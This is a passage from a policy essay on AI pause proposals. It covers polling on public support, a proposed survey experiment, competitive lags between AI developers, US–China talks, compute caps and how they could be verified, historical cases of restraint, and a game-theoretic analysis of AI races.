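In each pair, the group that was less sure AI would arrive ranked a pause higher. Expectations may not explain this, since the groups also differ in many other ways. The rankings also don't show how many people in each group supported a pause. The people who knew least about AI were also unusually likely to support unrestricted development, so some of them may have agreed with whatever the pollster proposed. Self-described advanced or expert AI users were an exception to the pattern. Only 71 percent of them expected expert-level AI, yet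 a pause was not among their top three.

The Future of Life Institute has an interest in the results. It organized the 2023 pause letter and published its call for a ban on superintelligence the same month the poll was completed. Before the policy questions, respondents read about the possible benefits as well as the risks, but they also read that critics warned of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. Anyone new to the subject would have learned a good deal about it before reaching the question on a pause.

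### How the list of answers changes the result

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which does polling and research to inform AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes how they answered when they had to choose between two options at a time.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
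| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | Standards, 66% to 21% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |

Support for the ban was 63 percent or 21 percent, depending on the alternative offered. A campaigner could quote the higher figure and an AI company the lower one, though both come from the same voters. AIPI thinks many people chose the ban mainly to reject having no rules, which seems right.

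Yet 82 percent also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This conditional ban may have done better because it allows AI to improve up to the human level, or because voters only had to agree with a statement rather than reject an attractive alternative.

AIPI wrote the questions itself, and it paired the option of mandatory standards with a promise to stop AI from being used to make biological weapons or escaping human control, which few people would vote against. In 2023, the established pollster YouGov repeated a set of AIPI's questions and got similar answers, which is some evidence that AIPI's way of finding respondents is sound. But YouGov used identical wording, so its poll could not reveal a bias in the wording.

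Every poll that lists a pause as an answer also has a more basic limitation, which is that it can't show whether respondents would have thought of a pause themselves. They don't have to come up with the idea, wonder whether sensible people discuss it, or risk looking naive by suggesting it. If inevitability claims work by keeping the option out of people's minds, the pollster has undone that effect before measuring it. A majority for a pause in such a poll shows only that people like the idea once someone offers it.

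Battiston and colleagues offered respondents nine policies, none of them a pause or a cap on AI development, so their results can't show whether anyone wanted one. Adding those options to the list wouldn't show whether people would have thought of them unprompted. To find that out, researchers have to ask people for their own ideas before showing them a list.

### A better experiment

An experiment could do this with four groups, who would all read the same short account of recent AI progress and its dangers. Each group's text would then end differently:

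- **No claim.** The text stops there.
- **Forecast.** AI will keep improving quickly unless governments change their policies.
- **No effect.** AI will keep improving quickly whatever governments do, because rivals will replace anyone who stops.
- **Open.** Governments have slowed other valuable technologies and could slow this one.

The "open" group matters because most people already expect advanced AI, so telling them it is coming may have no effect. The idea that governments could slow it down would be new to more of them.

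Participants would next write, in their own words, what, if anything, the government should do about AI. They would see a list of policies only after they had answered, and it would include a pause by their own country alone and a joint pause with inspections. People who did not know which text each participant had read would count the written answers that proposed some form of restraint.

The researchers should not ask the same participants whether they think AI can be slowed, since the question would reveal the idea being tested. Kay and colleagues faced a similar problem, so they checked that their tuition messages worked by testing them on a separate group of 183 students.

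The answers would help to distinguish between several ways the "no effect" text might work.

| What the text does | Restraint in written answers | Support for a pause alone, once listed | Support for a joint pause, once listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the option out of mind | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Makes people like AI more | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Convinces people that rivals would carry on | Falls | Falls | Little change |
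| Nothing, because people judge a pause on its merits | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is (80 percent power). The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

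n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the share who would support a pause without any message, d is the difference to be detected, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. If p is 50 percent, the formula becomes n = 3.92/d². For a difference of 5 points it gives 3.92/0.0025, or about 1,570 people.

| Difference to detect | People per group | For comparison |
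|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 250 | The size of each main group in the Cornell trial |
| 8 points | 610 | About the size of Menon and Zhang's groups |
| 6.7 points | 870 | The effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement |
| 5 points | 1,570 | A reasonable target |
| 2.6 points | 5,800 | The effect of their optimistic statement |

Four groups of 1,570 would total 6,280 people, fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed. The written answers would need a separate calculation, because far fewer people will name a pause themselves than will support one when it is listed. If 10 percent of the control group named some form of restraint and the "no effect" text halved that, about 430 people per group would be enough. If only 2 percent named it, detecting a fall to 1 percent would take about 2,300 people per group. The researchers could run a small pilot survey to find out which percentage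 is closer. They should also survey everyone again after two months, since the effects of political statements can fade by then.

The experiment should include officials, because members of the public don't write bills. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, which show that officials will answer researchers' questions about AI. Support for regulating AI was higher in the second survey, so officials' opinions change.

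There are far fewer officials than voters, so the sample would be small. With 100 officials in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points. Researchers could learn more from a small sample by showing each official several pairs of policies, as Lundgren and Tallberg did, with a pause among the features that vary. They could also ask each official in confidence whether they would support a joint pause if it came to a vote, and whether they would propose one themselves. An official who would support a pause but not propose it is keeping an option off the agenda, and the researchers could ask why.

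## How far competition binds, and whether belief in it adds to it

An official who would vote for a joint pause but never propose one may expect other companies, or China, to carry on anyway. By December 2026, researchers could check parts of that prediction. They knew roughly how far behind the rivals were and what Beijing had agreed to, but much less about what either side would do if the other stopped.

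### How closely rivals follow

The strategic claim is strongest for a single American company. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, the Chinese company Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). If Anthropic had stopped that month, three competitors would have been within five points of it.

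For the United States as a whole, the best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such a model lags by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

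This lag grows every day until the next release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, or 52 if counted to October 23, when the company began selling access to the model. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its own index. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train their models toward public questions, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

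Leading companies also hold back models that outsiders can't test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) highlights three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of anything the company had released. If Anthropic's internal models are two months ahead of its public ones, its lead over Moonshot is about five months, unless Moonshot is also holding models back.

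How long such a lead would last during a pause depends on how fast the follower improves when no one ahead of it is advancing. On Raschka's scale, the leading model scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. A follower that gained a third of a point a day, roughly the leaders' speed that fall, would close the gap in three months. At half that speed, it would take six months.

Chinese companies might well slow down if the American ones stopped. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, recalls that Chinese developers went quiet for two months after American companies tightened their defenses against distillation, and that some people took the silence as proof of it. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers a plain counterexample. Moonshot credits the success of its earlier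 model, K3, to original design work. But it could have collected training data before the defenses were tightened, and even a company that copies nothing learns from its rivals which methods are worth trying.

A lead of three to five months allows only limited restraint. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by two months, which fits within that lead. But Lifland estimates that the same wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which might use up the whole lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years. If so, the American lead is far too short, and only an agreement with China would be enough.

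### What China wants, and what it has agreed to

China's published plans focus more on using AI than on winning a race to superintelligence. In August 2025 its government set targets of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A month earlier it had proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Chinese companies can have more ambitious goals. DeepSeek, one of the best known, says it is trying to build artificial general intelligence. This evidence doesn't show whether Beijing would make its companies stop at some level of AI capability if Washington did the same.

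The US and Chinese governments talked about AI twice in the fall of 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

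After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The published agreements contain no limit on AI training.

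In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet people who call a joint pause hopeless usually blame China. Xi's statement doesn't show that he supports a pause, since a general call for human control commits China to nothing, and a country that is a few months behind has an obvious interest in rules that hold back the country ahead. Still, Washington has not offered China a joint pause, so an American official who says that China would never agree is making an untested prediction.

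### Whether a cap on compute would still bind

A cap binds if it stops developers from doing something they would otherwise do, and a cap of 10^26 operations per training run would have stopped little in 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of that year's Claude models stayed below it, including some that set new records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that a rule relying on this threshold alone had failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic now wants government oversight to begin at 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

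A lower cap would constrain developers, but not for long if it stayed fixed. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods need about a third as much. If so, a developer could match that model today with 10^26 operations, but would need more to match its successors. If methods improved threefold every year, a regulator would have to cut the cap to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three to keep developers at Fable 5.0's level.

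Compute still matters when methods improve. Suppose better methods triple what developers get from each operation every year, and the compute used in the largest runs would also triple every year without a cap. Effective compute, the product of the two, would grow ninefold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Measured in doublings, the cap would halve the rate of growth. If methods improved ninefold a year instead, the cap would cut that rate by only a third.

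A cap might also slow the improvement in methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In one made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. Developers under a low cap would get less out of such techniques and have fewer chances to discover them. A secret project with few chips would face the same limits, which should somewhat reassure people designing a treaty.

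A limit on pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI's Pachocki favors, has a different weakness in that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but reinforcement learning raised their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

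Limits on single training runs also leave most of a company's compute unrestricted. If a common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. The spending beyond such a run pays for serving customers and for the experiments that produce better algorithms. This is a good reason to limit the total compute used for research, as Dean and Larsen propose.

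### Checking that others have stopped

The smaller the training run that a treaty forbids, the easier it is to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, the same assumptions about chips give a rough idea of what inspectors would look for.

| Size of forbidden run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
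| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites and power companies, but one that draws half a megawatt could be in the basement of an office building. The treaty drafted at MIRI sets its limit at 10^24 operations, so it relies on tracking the chips themselves and would have governments register even small clusters. Tracking new chips is fairly practical because very few factories can make them, but chips that people have already bought and moved are harder to find.

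Inside a cooperative company, inspectors could learn much more. Under Dean and Larsen's method, each company would log every job its chips ran, including the chip-hours, the user, the model and the data. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. A company could cheat by labeling its research as something harmless. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up.

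The 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with strong auditing is small enough to verify a slowdown but perhaps not a pause. If the error is a share of all the compute a company uses, for Anthropic it would be roughly $2.4 billion of spending a year, enough to pay for 17 runs of 10^26 operations.

A cap on capabilities would not require counting chips, but someone would have to measure the capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They could spot a dangerous project that no benchmark would reveal. Anthropic has let some in, but no Chinese company is known to have accepted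 American evaluators, nor any American company Chinese ones.

Verification in late 2026 was therefore good enough to enforce rules within one country if its government insisted, but it had not been tried between rival countries. The claim that no means of enforcement exists was still largely accurate for a treaty, although some people by then knew how to start developing such means.

### Technologies that people held back

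Societies have held back valuable technologies before. Four cases come up often in arguments about AI.

| Technology | What people stood to gain | How long restraint lasted | What kept it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) | Discoveries, and later a new industry | About seven months for the moratorium of 1974–75, then strict rules for several years | An appeal by leading biologists, then conditions on federal grants |
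| Human germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Prevention of inherited disease, and fame | Since about 2015, with one known breach | Bans in at least 70 countries, and scientists' disapproval |
| Supersonic airliners in the United States | Faster travel and national prestige | Since 1971, though in 2025 President Trump ordered an end to the ban on flights over land | A vote in Congress to stop funding, then a rule against sonic booms |
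| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing | Since 1969 in the United States, and since 1975 under a treaty | A decision by President Nixon, then a treaty without inspections |

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the closest match for a pause in AI. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. At a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, they replaced the moratorium with safety precautions graded by risk, which officials relaxed as experience accumulated. The biologists had planned how to use the pause, and research started again. But they paused before there was an industry to object, since the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, didn't open until 1976. Most of the laboratories also depended on public grants, whereas the leading AI companies spend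 billions of dollars that no grant agency can withhold.

Germline editing shows that a norm can survive a violation. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. Others did not rush to follow. However, parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, and a country that edited its children would wait decades for any advantage, while an AI company can profit from a better model within weeks.

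Supersonic airliners are a rare case in which the strategic claim, that rivals would continue if one country stopped, was correct and stopping still did no harm. President Kennedy launched the American program in 1963, a day after Pan Am took options on the British and French Concorde. When Congress ended the funding eight years later, Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on and built aircraft that lost money. The fact that rivals will continue is a reason to keep going only if what they are building is worth having, and few people doubt that AI is.

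The history of biological weapons is the most worrying of the four. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly expanded its program and ran it for almost two decades, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. The United States lost little by complying, because it had nuclear weapons and considered biological weapons unreliable in war. A country that secretly trained far more capable AI for even two years might gain an advantage that its rivals could never make up.

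So the cases refute the general belief that nobody can hold technology back, but not the narrower view, held by the founders of Mechanize, that people never give up quick and overwhelming advantages. None of the four cases involved a technology that offered both large profits and military power. They are also better guides to bans than to slowdowns, which require each side to give up less.

### When belief can cause a race

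Claims that nobody will stop can affect competition by changing what each side expects the other to do, since each side's best choice can depend on that expectation. A small game shows when this matters. Unlike the teams in the 2013 race model, both players here can hold back completely. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
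|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the other side restrains itself with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q for restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, for racing. Restraint is better when 4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3.

This is an assurance game. If both sides expect restraint, both hold back and each gets a payoff of 4. If both expect a race, both race and each gets 2. Neither side would gain by changing course alone, although both prefer mutual restraint.

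Suppose a government puts q, the chance that its rival holds back, at 80 percent. Restraint is worth 3.2 to it and racing 2.8, so it holds back. Its advisers then persuade it that nobody can stop AI, and q falls to 50 percent. Restraint is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. The rival sees this and races too. The advisers' claim then appears correct, even though their advice started the race.

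If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser permanently, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q. Restraint would be better only if q were greater than 2, which is impossible because q is a probability. Each side therefore races whatever it believes about the other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a claim that racing is inevitable is accurate and doesn't change what either side chooses.

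Inevitability claims add to a race only if it is an assurance game, in which each government prefers restraint as long as it thinks its rivals are likely enough to show restraint too. The claims also have to lower some government's estimate of that likelihood below the level it needs to hold back. A government whose estimate is already too low, say 30 percent, will race with or without them.

Policy can change the payoffs as well as the beliefs. If the payoff from racing alone is T, and T is less than 4, the threshold is 2/(6 − T). Inspections with a penalty of 2 for cheating would bring T from 5 back down to 3, so that enough trust could again make restraint the better choice. Reducing the loss from being the only one to stop also helps. If the payoff from restraint alone were 1 instead of 0, with T at 3, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. A company that pauses but stays ready to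 resume quickly is trying to reduce this loss.

Even the prisoner's dilemma allows restraint if the players meet repeatedly and each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. With these payoffs, that threat is enough whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three. The threat fails if cheating once can win the game outright, which many people fear is the case with superintelligence.

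### Telling the two games apart

Public statements can't settle which game describes AI. A government in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say it would stop if others did, because it gains if they believe it and stop. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talk can be just as uninformative in an assurance game. In the first version above, a player who has decided to race gets 3 if the other side holds back and 2 if it doesn't, so that player would also promise restraint.

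Costly actions are better evidence. Several would favor the assurance game:

- A rival slows down after it sees another developer do so, when it could have used the time to get ahead.
- A government opens its own data centers to foreign inspectors in return for the same access.
- Private planning documents rank a verified joint pause above a secret lead.

A country would be behaving as in the prisoner's dilemma if it turned down an agreement it knew it could verify, sped up when its rival stopped, or cheated while confident that the other side was complying.

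Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic was delaying its next training run by about six weeks while continuing its other research. If OpenAI and Google delay theirs too, that would be mild evidence for an assurance game among American companies, but a failure to follow would prove little because Anthropic's delay was so limited.

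The answer could also differ between companies and states. Lawmakers can make racing alone unprofitable for an American company by imposing fines, but nobody can fine China or the United States in that way. For states, the answer depends largely on whether a lead of a few months brings lasting dominance or only a brief advantage, and no one has good evidence on that yet.

### Expectations that industries plan around

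Claims that a technology is inevitable can also speed up its development through investment. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip argued in 1998 that the prediction became a target. Chipmakers designed products for the date when they expected the next generation of equipment, and equipment makers worked to that date because they expected the chipmakers to be ready. A company that planned for slower progress would have released its products late. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what companies needed to have ready and by when.

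Belief in Moore's law wasn't enough to sustain it. The law worked as a target because it was just about achievable. Engineers had to find a way to make each generation of chips, and when that became too hard and expensive, doubling slowed despite expectations. Many other confident forecasts, such as those for fusion power, never became shared targets for an industry.

AI companies and their suppliers now plan around a similar expectation. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to You's figures. Chip factories and data centers take years to build, so people who expect much more capable AI later pay for them now. If investors thought a long pause was likely, they would lend less, and progress would probably slow before any law took effect. No study seems to have measured this effect.

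With the chip roadmaps, rivals also agreed in public on a timetable. An industry that can coordinate on a fast schedule might coordinate on a slower one, though competition law is stricter about agreements to hold back a product. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that, for this reason, some forms of coordination on pace would need government support.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied a similar idea to states in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the danger of a race from the danger of talking about one. They argued that the talk could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and making rivals less willing to talk to each other. They had no measurements of either effect.

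The Cold War offers ambiguous evidence on whether belief in competition adds to it. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had planned for. President Kennedy still built about a thousand missiles, so the false belief can't have been his only reason. But it had helped create the political demand for them.

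Biological weapons are a clearer example. By 1991, the Soviet Union had spent almost twenty years racing against an American program that no longer existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the secret Soviet program, wrote after emigrating that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying when they said they had given up such weapons. He changed his mind only after visiting the old American sites in December 1991.
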